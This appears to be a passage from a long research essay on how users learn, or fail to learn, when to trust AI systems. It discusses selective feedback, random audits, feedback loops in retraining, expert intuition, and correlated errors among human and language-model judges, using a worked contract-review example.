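The hot stove effect can lead a user of AI to see a failure region that does not exist. Suppose a user handles ten types of contract, five of each a month, and the system is equally reliable on all ten. The user learns of every error and stops using the system for a type of contract after one error on it. Each type has a 38% chance of an error within a year, so by then the user will have given up on nearly four of the ten types on average. Chance alone determines which types these are, although the result looks like local distrust, and the user will never collect the evidence to correct it.

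In Denrell's mechanism, people who trust something too much keep using it and learn how well it works, which corrects their trust. Users who accept the system's answers without checking them do not get this correction. They can trust the system too much on amended contracts and too little on leases for years without seeing anything that contradicts either belief.

### Random audits

Testing one's own judgment usually involves some loss. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and risk losing tips. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this dilemma would always choose to run the test.

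The equivalent for an AI system is an audit, which is a full check of cases chosen at random, whatever the system or its user decided. Suppose a computer picks 5% of all contracts at random and sends them to outside counsel. Each contract is equally likely to be picked, whether its answer looks strange or obvious and whether the client stayed or left. On average, the audit includes 5% of each kind of error, and the error rate among audited amended contracts is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all amended contracts. If lawyers chose which contracts to check, they would mostly choose answers that looked odd, so they would tend to miss errors where the answer came from the original clause, because those answers look normal.

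The contracts do not all need the same chance of being selected. A firm could audit 20% of some contracts and 2% of others, provided it counts each error found in the first group as 5 errors and each one in the second as 50. But every contract needs some chance of selection, or the audit will have the same blind spot as the bail data.

For one user, a 5% audit reveals very little. A group that pools its results and handles 10,000 contracts a month, as 200 such users would, learns much more:

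| Expected in one year | One user | Group of 200 users |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts handled | 600 | 120,000 |
| Contracts audited | 30 | 6,000 |
| Amended contracts among those audited | 0.6 | 120 |
| Errors found on amended contracts | 0.18 | 36 |
| Errors found on other contracts | 0.06 | 12 |

A lone user has a 79% chance of finding no errors in a year, and would wait more than five years on average to find the first error on an amended contract. The group finds five such errors in less than two months, which could be enough to identify amendments as a source of errors among a million candidate regions. After a year, it can estimate the error rate on amended contracts at roughly 22% to 38%. In both cases, each user needs 30 hours of counsel's time a year, at an hour per contract.

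Pooling works only if the users have the same version of the system and keep records that someone can compare. Law firms may also be unwilling to share clients' contracts. Pooling also doesn't help with a failure region that only one member encounters. If only one firm handles contracts in Welsh, only that firm's 30 audits a year will include any.

An audit also needs ground truth that someone can establish, and for some questions nobody can. Counsel can work out the right answer about a contract today, without waiting for a client to try to leave, so here an audit overcomes both delay and selective feedback. But if the amendment is missing from counsel's file too, the audit will confirm the wrong answer. Auditing bail decisions would mean releasing some defendants whom the judge wanted to detain, because a detained defendant cannot fail to return to court.

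Auditing mammograms would require a better test than a second look at the same image. Giving an MRI scan to a random 5% of the women in the MASAI trial's AI group would have taken about 2,650 scans. Even if MRI had revealed every tumour that later became an interval cancer in those women, the audit would have found about four of the group's 82 interval cancers.

### Training on decisions that may be wrong

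Hidden errors can also carry over into later versions of a system. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) considers a healthcare company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses. The doctors then make new diagnoses with the model's help, and the company uses these to train the next model. It also judges each model by how well its diagnoses match the doctors'. The models get better with each round if doctors improve on their suggestions, but get worse if the suggestions mislead doctors. The company cannot tell which is happening unless it measures the ground truth.

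Suppose the vendor of the contract system retrains it on the answers that lawyers have approved or changed. The lawyers correct a third of the wrong answers but also change one in a hundred right answers to wrong ones. If the new version learns their answers perfectly, its error rate falls from 30% to about 21% on amended contracts and rises from 0.2% to 1.1% on other contracts. Since few contracts are amended, the overall error rate almost doubles, from 0.8% to 1.5%. Yet the vendor would score the new version as perfect, because it measures agreement with the lawyers' answers. The group's audit would find about 91 errors in a year instead of 48.

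If the lawyers kept up the same habits, repeated retraining would bring the error rate on both kinds of contract to about 2.9%. Sühr and colleagues call this a stable point, and show that a system can settle at a poor one. To see where a real system might settle, they had 1,408 people each solve ten knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People received suggestions from models of varying quality. They improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality, and the researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the greatest possible value. But people sometimes submitted solutions worse than the suggested ones, although comparing the two was fairly easy, and paying them for better solutions made no difference.

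Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses or following up with patients. At a minimum, they say, companies should train models only on decisions they are confident enough in. That would keep some errors out of the training data, but it could also exclude the most useful cases. If lawyers are less sure about amended contracts, the vendor will drop many of them, and the next version will be trained on fewer of the contracts where the system most needs to improve.

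## When experience produces sound judgment of a system

A lawyer who has used the contract system for a year without seeing an audit may still have a feel for when to trust it. Psychologists have studied when this kind of intuition deserves confidence, mostly in professions unrelated to AI.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. He continued to feel sure even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

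Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree on many points, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. The professional must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

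Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

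An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because skilled players find better bets, even though they lose many of them. So a user could in principle learn to judge the system's work on amended contracts well, even though the system gets seven in ten of them right. But the user's confidence is poor evidence of that skill, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same.

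Sound judgment also depends on the task. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts partly because they had studied different fields. Those who found flawed judgment had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found impressive skill had studied experts in static subjects such as physics. In the studies Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts did well, and stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor may be expert at assessing accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

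Weather forecasters are the standard example of good judgment under uncertainty. Their probabilities are reliable if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from US programmes that forecasters can be this reliable. They make similar forecasts every day and soon see the result. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that accuracy varied far more between forecasting tasks than between forecasters. Forecasters are less successful with hail than with ordinary rain and temperature.

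Physicians did much worse than forecasters in a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981). They estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with a cough before seeing an X-ray. When they put the chance at about 88%, fewer than one in five patients had the disease. Some of this overestimation may have been caution, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Physicians also have less opportunity to learn, because in ordinary practice they X-ray mainly the patients they already suspect.

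### Kind and wicked environments

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In the early 20th century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease, and his predictions always came true because his unwashed hands were spreading it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is plentiful and accurate.

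Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the distinction more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

Users of an AI system can run into several such differences. Some outcomes may be missing from their experience, as with selective feedback. The cases may change, as when a firm that learned to use the system on leases starts giving it loan agreements. Users can also bring about the results they expect. Someone who thinks a system writes poor letters may give it careless instructions, get poor letters back, and take them as confirmation.

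More experience does not necessarily correct a systematic difference between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. A firm that hears only about the errors its clients uncover would underestimate the error rate on amended contracts just as badly after a million more such contracts, and would be more confident in its estimate. People also tend to assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and colleagues add that even someone who knows observations are missing has no obviously correct way to allow for them.

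A user's feel for an AI system is trustworthy only if four conditions are met. The system's failures must follow cues that the user can perceive, and those cues must keep their meaning over time. The user must find out promptly and clearly whether answers were right, and must see enough cases, including enough failures. If any of these conditions is not met, the user's feel for the system deserves little trust, although records and audits might still show where it fails.

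### Whether failures follow cues people can use

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how the pattern of an AI's errors affects how well people learn where it fails. Participants inspected simulated products from an assembly line and chose whether to accept an AI's verdict on each one. The AI made errors on products with certain combinations of visible features. People made better use of the AI when the combination was simple and when the AI erred consistently on products that had it.

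The contract system's boundary is simple but inconsistent, so most of what a user sees on amended contracts is success.

Rarity is a separate difficulty because it leaves people with too little practice to discover the cues that predict an error, even when those cues are strong. An amendment, for example, makes an error by the contract system 150 times as likely. Kahneman and Klein describe picking out the few borrowers who will default as a low-validity task because defaults are so uncommon, but that reasoning seems too broad as a general rule.

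Other systems may offer no simple cue to when they are wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. It was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree, a branching series of questions about a case, to predict where the first model would be wrong. The full tree had 517 nodes but was only 66% accurate, so a user who memorised it would still have been a mediocre judge of when the model was wrong. Income depends on many things that a census does not record, so many of the errors probably had no cause visible in the data.

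Behzad and colleagues also had 272 people make the income predictions themselves, with ten practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus. Everyone learned after each case whether their own decision had been correct. The groups differed in what they saw of the AI:

| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
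| Its prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Its prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Participants who saw only the AI's predictions would have scored 80% if they had accepted all of them. They evidently did not learn when to disagree from fifty rounds of immediate feedback, and displaying a number on the screen helped more than the feedback did.

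The confidence score also made some of the AI's errors more persuasive. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers chose the cases so that the confidence score was low for four of these errors and high for the other four. People who saw the score were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors than people who saw only the prediction, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones.

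### When an update moves the errors

Even a user who has learned the right cue may lose the benefit when the vendor changes the system. In the experiments reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI partway through the task. An update that made the AI more accurate overall could still worsen people's results if the new version failed where they had learned to trust the old one.

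For example, suppose the contract system's users have learned to check every amended contract and always catch the errors there. Out of 10,000 contracts, the system makes about 80 errors, the users catch 60, and 20 get through. Now the vendor releases a version that handles amended contracts as well as others but makes errors in 10% of contracts with an automatic renewal clause. If 2% of contracts have such a clause, and none of these has been amended, the new version makes only about 40 errors, half as many as before. But the users still check amended contracts, where they now find almost no errors, so about 39 errors get through, nearly twice as many as before.

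Users would need some time to notice the errors on renewal contracts. A user with 50 contracts a month gets one renewal contract a month, and an error on one about every ten months. In the meantime, the old habit of checking amended contracts seems to work perfectly, because every amended contract they check is fine.

An update can change which errors a system makes even if its overall performance stays about the same, and users then have to relearn where it fails. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of a mammography AI that flagged almost the same number of interval cancers, but not the same ones. If a vendor reported only accuracy, users would have no sign that the errors had changed.

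### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People can learn quickly when the conditions are good. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed each of 200 people 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. People then judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgment.

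Every colour had the same number of dots, so nobody could do better than chance by looking at them, and the only useful cue was the AI's confidence score. The AI was right half the time. In the standard condition, it was usually right when its score was above 50% and usually wrong when it was below. The overconfident AI gave higher scores throughout, so the best dividing line between trusting and rejecting its answers was about 75%. For the underconfident AI, the line was about 25%. In the fourth condition the scores were reversed, so low confidence meant that the AI was probably right.

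| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence almost as well as they learned to use a sensible confidence score. Someone who knew the pattern perfectly would have scored about 97%.

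Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a short formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks it is right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is the weight they give to the score. After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v. Baseline trust changes by a fraction of the difference. The weight changes by a fraction of the difference multiplied by ln(c / (1 − c)), so a very confident mistake changes the weight more than a less confident one.

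At the start, the average person thought an AI that reported 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. In the overconfident condition, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose to nearly 3. A person with those values stops believing the AI when its stated confidence drops below about two-thirds, which is fairly close to the best cutoff.

When the scores were reversed, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their average w had dropped to about zero, so they had apparently learned to ignore the score without discovering that it was reversed. Those who did discover this had started with much the same expectations but revised them far faster, especially after the AI was wrong.

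Dreyfuss and Raux found that most people expect a machine to fail on hard questions and do well on easy ones. A user whose AI system fails on easy questions may, like the slower participants, conclude only that difficulty doesn't predict where it will fail.

The experiment also made learning easier than it is in real use. Participants had one cue, displayed as a number, and half the AI's answers were wrong, so they typically saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. A user of the contract system would need about 3,100 contracts, or more than five years of work, to see as many, even if somebody pointed out every error the same day. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback. They tested people in a single sitting, so nobody knows how much the participants would have remembered a month later.

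A firm could shorten those years by having its lawyers practise on old contracts with known answers. Hogarth and colleagues favour deliberately building kind environments. In their work, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The practice contracts would need to include the kinds of case where the system fails, and the firm would need to repeat the exercise after an update.

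### A nine-to-one pattern that most people missed

Stall Catchers is an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave 58 players a simulated AI assistant that was right on 75% of the videos. The players saw 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the correct answer after each. They then saw 40 more with advice but no answers.

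The assistant made ten mistakes in each set of 40. For one group of players, these were split evenly between stalled vessels that it called flowing and flowing vessels that it called stalled. For a second group, nine of the ten were stalled vessels, and for a third, nine were flowing vessels. These patterns are about as simple as patterns of errors can be, and the feedback in the first set was immediate and clear.

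Afterwards, 72% of the players said they did not know what types of error the assistant made or were unsure whether they knew. Of the 33 players in the two lopsided groups who answered a more specific question, 21 thought it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel. Nine correctly named the kind on which it made more errors, and three named the other kind. Random guessing among the three answers would have produced about 11 correct answers, slightly more than the players gave, although nine of the 12 who chose one kind were right.

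Ten errors should have been enough for a statistician to detect the bias, because an assistant equally likely to err in either direction would produce a split of nine to one or more only about 2% of the time. The players, however, were busy judging difficult videos. The researchers asked about the assistant's errors after each set, and these answers came after the second, when the players had gone 40 videos without feedback. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and enough rapid feedback. The Stall Catchers result doesn't refute this, since ten errors may be too few for someone who isn't keeping count. But it suggests that people learn less about a system from working alongside it, even with prompt feedback, than from a task like the one with the dots, where their only job was to judge the AI.

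The players also rated the assistant's performance higher once the feedback stopped, from 2.45 out of 5 after the videos with answers to 3.32 after the videos without, although it was equally accurate in both sets. Without answers, they could no longer be sure when it was wrong. They may also have become used to it.

The players' behaviour could reflect their own skill at judging vessels, rather than knowledge of the assistant that their answers didn't show. They rejected 68% of the wrong recommendations from the assistant that mostly mistook flowing vessels for stalled ones, and only 48% from the one that mostly missed stalls. Before they had any assistant, these groups had been right about 77% of flowing vessels and 56% of stalled ones, so they were better at rejecting the kind of mistake that they could see for themselves. The same could be true of the nine best players, who rejected 80%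 of all the wrong recommendations and had scored 88% on their own.

### Knowing the AI or knowing mammograms

Experts face the same ambiguity. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was sometimes a commercial AI and sometimes another radiologist. The second reader saw boxes around whatever the first reader had found suspicious, and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones.

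The second readers corrected some kinds of AI false alarm more often than others. They corrected 63% of those on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), 46% of those on benign microcalcifications (much finer deposits), and 21% of those on benign masses.

This could be local distrust of just the right kind. All 33 macrocalcifications that the AI marked were harmless, whereas about three-quarters of the masses it marked were cancers. A reader who knew those figures but could not judge any single mark would do well to dismiss every macrocalcification and accept every mass. (In ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer, many more of the marked masses would be harmless, and accepting them all would be a bad policy.)

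A radiologist who knew nothing about the AI could have produced the same pattern. Most of the cancers in the study appeared as masses, and none appeared as macrocalcifications alone. A radiologist has reason to dismiss a macrocalcification and worry about a mass, regardless of who or what marked it.

One could separate the two explanations by comparing how readers treat the same kind of harmless finding when a person marked it and when the AI did, but Sossavi and colleagues break down corrections by type of finding only for the AI's errors. They report that, when the first reading was equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. This may be because readers were suitably suspicious of the AI. But the researchers hid the first reader's identity in half the readings, and the AI's mistakes may have been more obvious to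 a radiologist, while two radiologists are more likely to be fooled by the same thing.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was and 13.6% when they did not, so some of them probably used what they believed about the AI. Practice with feedback contributed little to those beliefs. Two of the four readers had never worked with the tool, none received feedback during the study, and all four had read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures beforehand.

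The second readers also doubted the AI in some cases where it was right. In 13 readings, the AI had marked a real cancer and the second reader dismissed it. This never happened when a radiologist had done the first reading. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

A more direct test would ask readers to predict the AI's errors before they saw any boxes. Radiologists who knew the AI could predict that a coarse calcification on an unmarked image would probably raise a false alarm. Those who knew only mammograms might recognise the calcification as harmless but have no reason to expect the AI to mark it. Knowing the AI would help more with the benign masses, because the readers seldom recognised those false alarms by looking at them.

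## Using agreement when no answer key exists

Users who never learn the right answers can still judge a system by comparing its answers with their own, but this works badly when the system is better than they are. With three or more judges, agreement can sometimes replace an answer key, provided the judges don't make the same mistakes.

### Trusting a system that agrees

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three experiments in which participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. A pilot study had shown which cases people felt confident about and what most people predicted for each.

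The first experiment had 301 participants, who began with 20 cases that people usually feel confident about. The model's predictions matched the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but 70% of them were correct in every group. Nobody learned which predictions were correct. Everyone then saw the same model predictions for the same ten cases that people feel unsure about. When participants disagreed with the model on these, the 100% group was more likely than the 40% group to switch to its prediction, by about half a standard deviation. The 100% group also followed the model more often when it was wrong.

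This preference had little to do with how much the model could help. On six of the first 20 cases, most people were confidently wrong. The model that always gave the majority's answer was wrong on exactly those six. People relied least on the model that agreed least often, even though it got all six right and made its own six mistakes on cases that most people could handle by themselves.

In the second experiment, 466 people learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the last ten. Their reliance then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. Among people who saw the 80% figure, those who had often disagreed with the model relied on it slightly more, if anything. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves. An accuracy figure is a better guide than agreement, but it averages over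 all cases. A lawyer who hears that the contract system is 99.2% accurate has good reason to stop worrying about disagreements, including those on amended contracts.

The third experiment had 402 participants and did not show them the model's accuracy. It varied whether people's agreements with the model, and their disagreements, were mostly on cases they felt sure about. Disagreeing on such cases reduced people's reliance on the model, but only if their agreements had also been mostly on cases they felt sure about. This evidence is weaker because the groups ended up agreeing with the model at different rates, and Lu and Yin excluded about a quarter of the participants to make the rates similar.

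Agreement can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. On ten hard cases, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the recommendation matched the participant's prediction in one, five or nine cases. Among people who were not told the outcomes, those with five matches rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those with one match. The researchers found no such effect among people who were told the outcomes. Participants got only 45% of the hard cases right, so their extra confidence had no basis.

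Agreement had little effect on reliance in this experiment. The choice of cases may explain why this differs from Lu and Yin's result. When people feel sure of an answer, a disagreement looks like the model's mistake, but on a hard case the mistake could be theirs or the model's.

### What a disagreement means when the system is better

If a lawyer is right more often than not, and the lawyer's errors are independent of the system's, a more accurate system will agree with the lawyer more often, so agreement has some value as a measure. But the differences in agreement can be tiny. On yes-or-no questions, a lawyer who is right 90% of the time would agree with a perfect system 90% of the time and with the contract system 89.4% of the time. A system that copied all the lawyer's mistakes would agree 100% of the time.

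Individual disagreements are just as hard to interpret. If the system's error rate is e and the lawyer's accuracy is h, the chance that a disagreement is the system's fault is eh / (eh + (1 − e)(1 − h)). For this lawyer, 10,000 contracts would produce the following disagreements:

| | Contracts | Disagreements | System is wrong | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended | 200 | 68 | 54 | 79% |
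| Other | 9,800 | 996 | 18 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,064 | 72 | 7% |

As with the lawyers who were right 95% of the time, only someone who already knows about the amendments can tell which disagreements to pursue. Anyone else has to sort through 1,064 disagreements, 93% of which come from the lawyer's mistakes.

The lawyer could consider only disagreements on answers they feel sure about, as people seem to do. This works if the lawyer's confidence is extremely reliable. If they are right 99.9% of the time when sure, about 89% of those disagreements are the system's errors. If they are right only 97% of the time, about 21% are.

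The rate of disagreement is more informative than any single case. The lawyer disagrees with the system on 34% of amended contracts and 10% of the others, so comparing the two rates would reveal a problem with the answers on amended contracts. It would not reveal whether the system or the lawyer was at fault, because two judges who are right 90% and 70% of the time disagree on 34% of questions, whichever of them is the lawyer.

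### Measuring accuracy with three judges

A third judge can settle who is at fault, without anyone knowing a single right answer. Suppose three judges answer many yes-or-no questions, and are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each does better than chance and is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

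p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Write c₁₂ for twice this rate minus one. Multiplying out gives

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the terms for judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would agree as follows:

| Judges | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
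| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Someone who knew only these rates would calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 for judge 1. The square root is 0.8, so p₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for judge 2 and 0.7 for judge 3.

The formula can give wrong accuracies if any of its assumptions fails. The square root of 0.64 could be −0.8, which would mean that judge 1 is right only 10% of the time. Three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree at the same rates, so using the positive root requires assuming that the judges are better than chance. The formula can also mislead when judges are more accurate on one answer than on the other. Suppose three judges ignore the questions and each says "no" at random 95% of the time. Each pair agrees on 90.5% of questions, and the formula gives every judge an accuracy of 95%. If half the right answers are "yes", their real accuracy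 is 50%.

For the amended contracts, the judges could be the system and two lawyers who are each right 90% of the time. The lawyers would agree with each other on 82% of these contracts and with the system on 66%, which implies that the system is right 70% of the time. With 200 amended contracts, this estimate would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the truth, compared with 6 points if a complete answer key were used. The method is much less efficient where the system is far more accurate than the lawyers, as it is on ordinary contracts. There, it would need about 11 times as many cases as an answer key to measure the system's accuracy equally well.

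In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It allows for more than two possible answers and for judges who recognise some answers better than others. A typical calculation starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer key. It uses the key to estimate how often each judge confuses one answer with another, then uses those estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right. It repeats these two steps, with the recalculated answers as the new key, until the results barely change.

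Machine learning researchers now use similar methods to combine labels from crowd workers and simple rules when they have no correct labels for training a model. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) takes the sources three at a time and solves for their accuracies directly, which was on average 170 times faster than earlier approaches. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that three sources are enough even if each source's accuracy differs between answers, provided that we know how common each answer is and that the sources' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. It also gives a bound on the likely error of the estimates, but halving that bound takes 16 times as many cases.

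### Errors that all the judges share

When judges make the same errors, these methods can misestimate their accuracy without any visible sign. Suppose the judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% answer 1,000 questions. All three agree on 510 of them, and are right on 504 of those. Now suppose instead that 100 of those 504 questions fool all three judges, so their shared answer is wrong. Their real accuracies are then 80%, 70% and 60%. But their answers are the same as before, so they agree at the same rates, and the formula still gives 90%, 80% and 70%.

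Adding judges does not rule out an error they all share. If four judges err independently, their four accuracies determine all six agreement rates between pairs, so rates that don't fit together can reveal that some of the judges share errors. But if a trap fools all four, the rates can still fit perfectly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that when judges give scores, neither the scores nor the differences between them can reveal an error common to all the judges without an outside reference or further assumptions.

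If only two of the three judges share errors, the formula can rate the most accurate judge as the least accurate. Suppose a firm compares the contract system with a second AI system and one lawyer. On amended contracts, both systems are right 70% of the time and always give the same answer, while the lawyer is right 90% of the time. The systems agree with each other on every contract and with the lawyer on 66%. The formula then gives both systems an accuracy of 100% and the lawyer 66%. A firm that relied on these estimates would trust the systems over the lawyer on amended contracts, when the lawyer should overrule them.

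Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of language models on opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false.

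The remaining shared errors were consistent. Two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look just like two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no number of unlabelled answers is enough to tell these cases apart without further assumptions. A contract system that answers from the original clause would probably be consistent too, saying that the client may leave and denying that the client has to stay.

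### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

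Models also agree on wrong answers to legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlation is a convenient measure of how much two judges' errors overlap. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. If k judges have an average correlation of r, they provide roughly as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent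 ones.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly less than a simple majority vote. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable minority readings. But the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

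People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth four to six independent ones on the same kinds of task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two replies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation among leading models, which suggests they don't share errors simply because they fail only on the hardest questions.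 However, the paper measured difficulty by how weaker models did, which may be a poor guide to what strong models find hard. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the correlation, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions.

Correlations between pairs of models still do not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the first two err independently. If the third errs only when exactly one of the others does, all three never fail together. If it errs only when the others are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. In both cases, the errors of every pair are uncorrelated.

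*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and directly measures how often whole groups of models fail together. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), while estimates from the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Because there were only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

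Shared errors also bias models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Replacing a human judge with a model can therefore reproduce the bias that Lu and Yin found in people.

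### When agreement among models is informative

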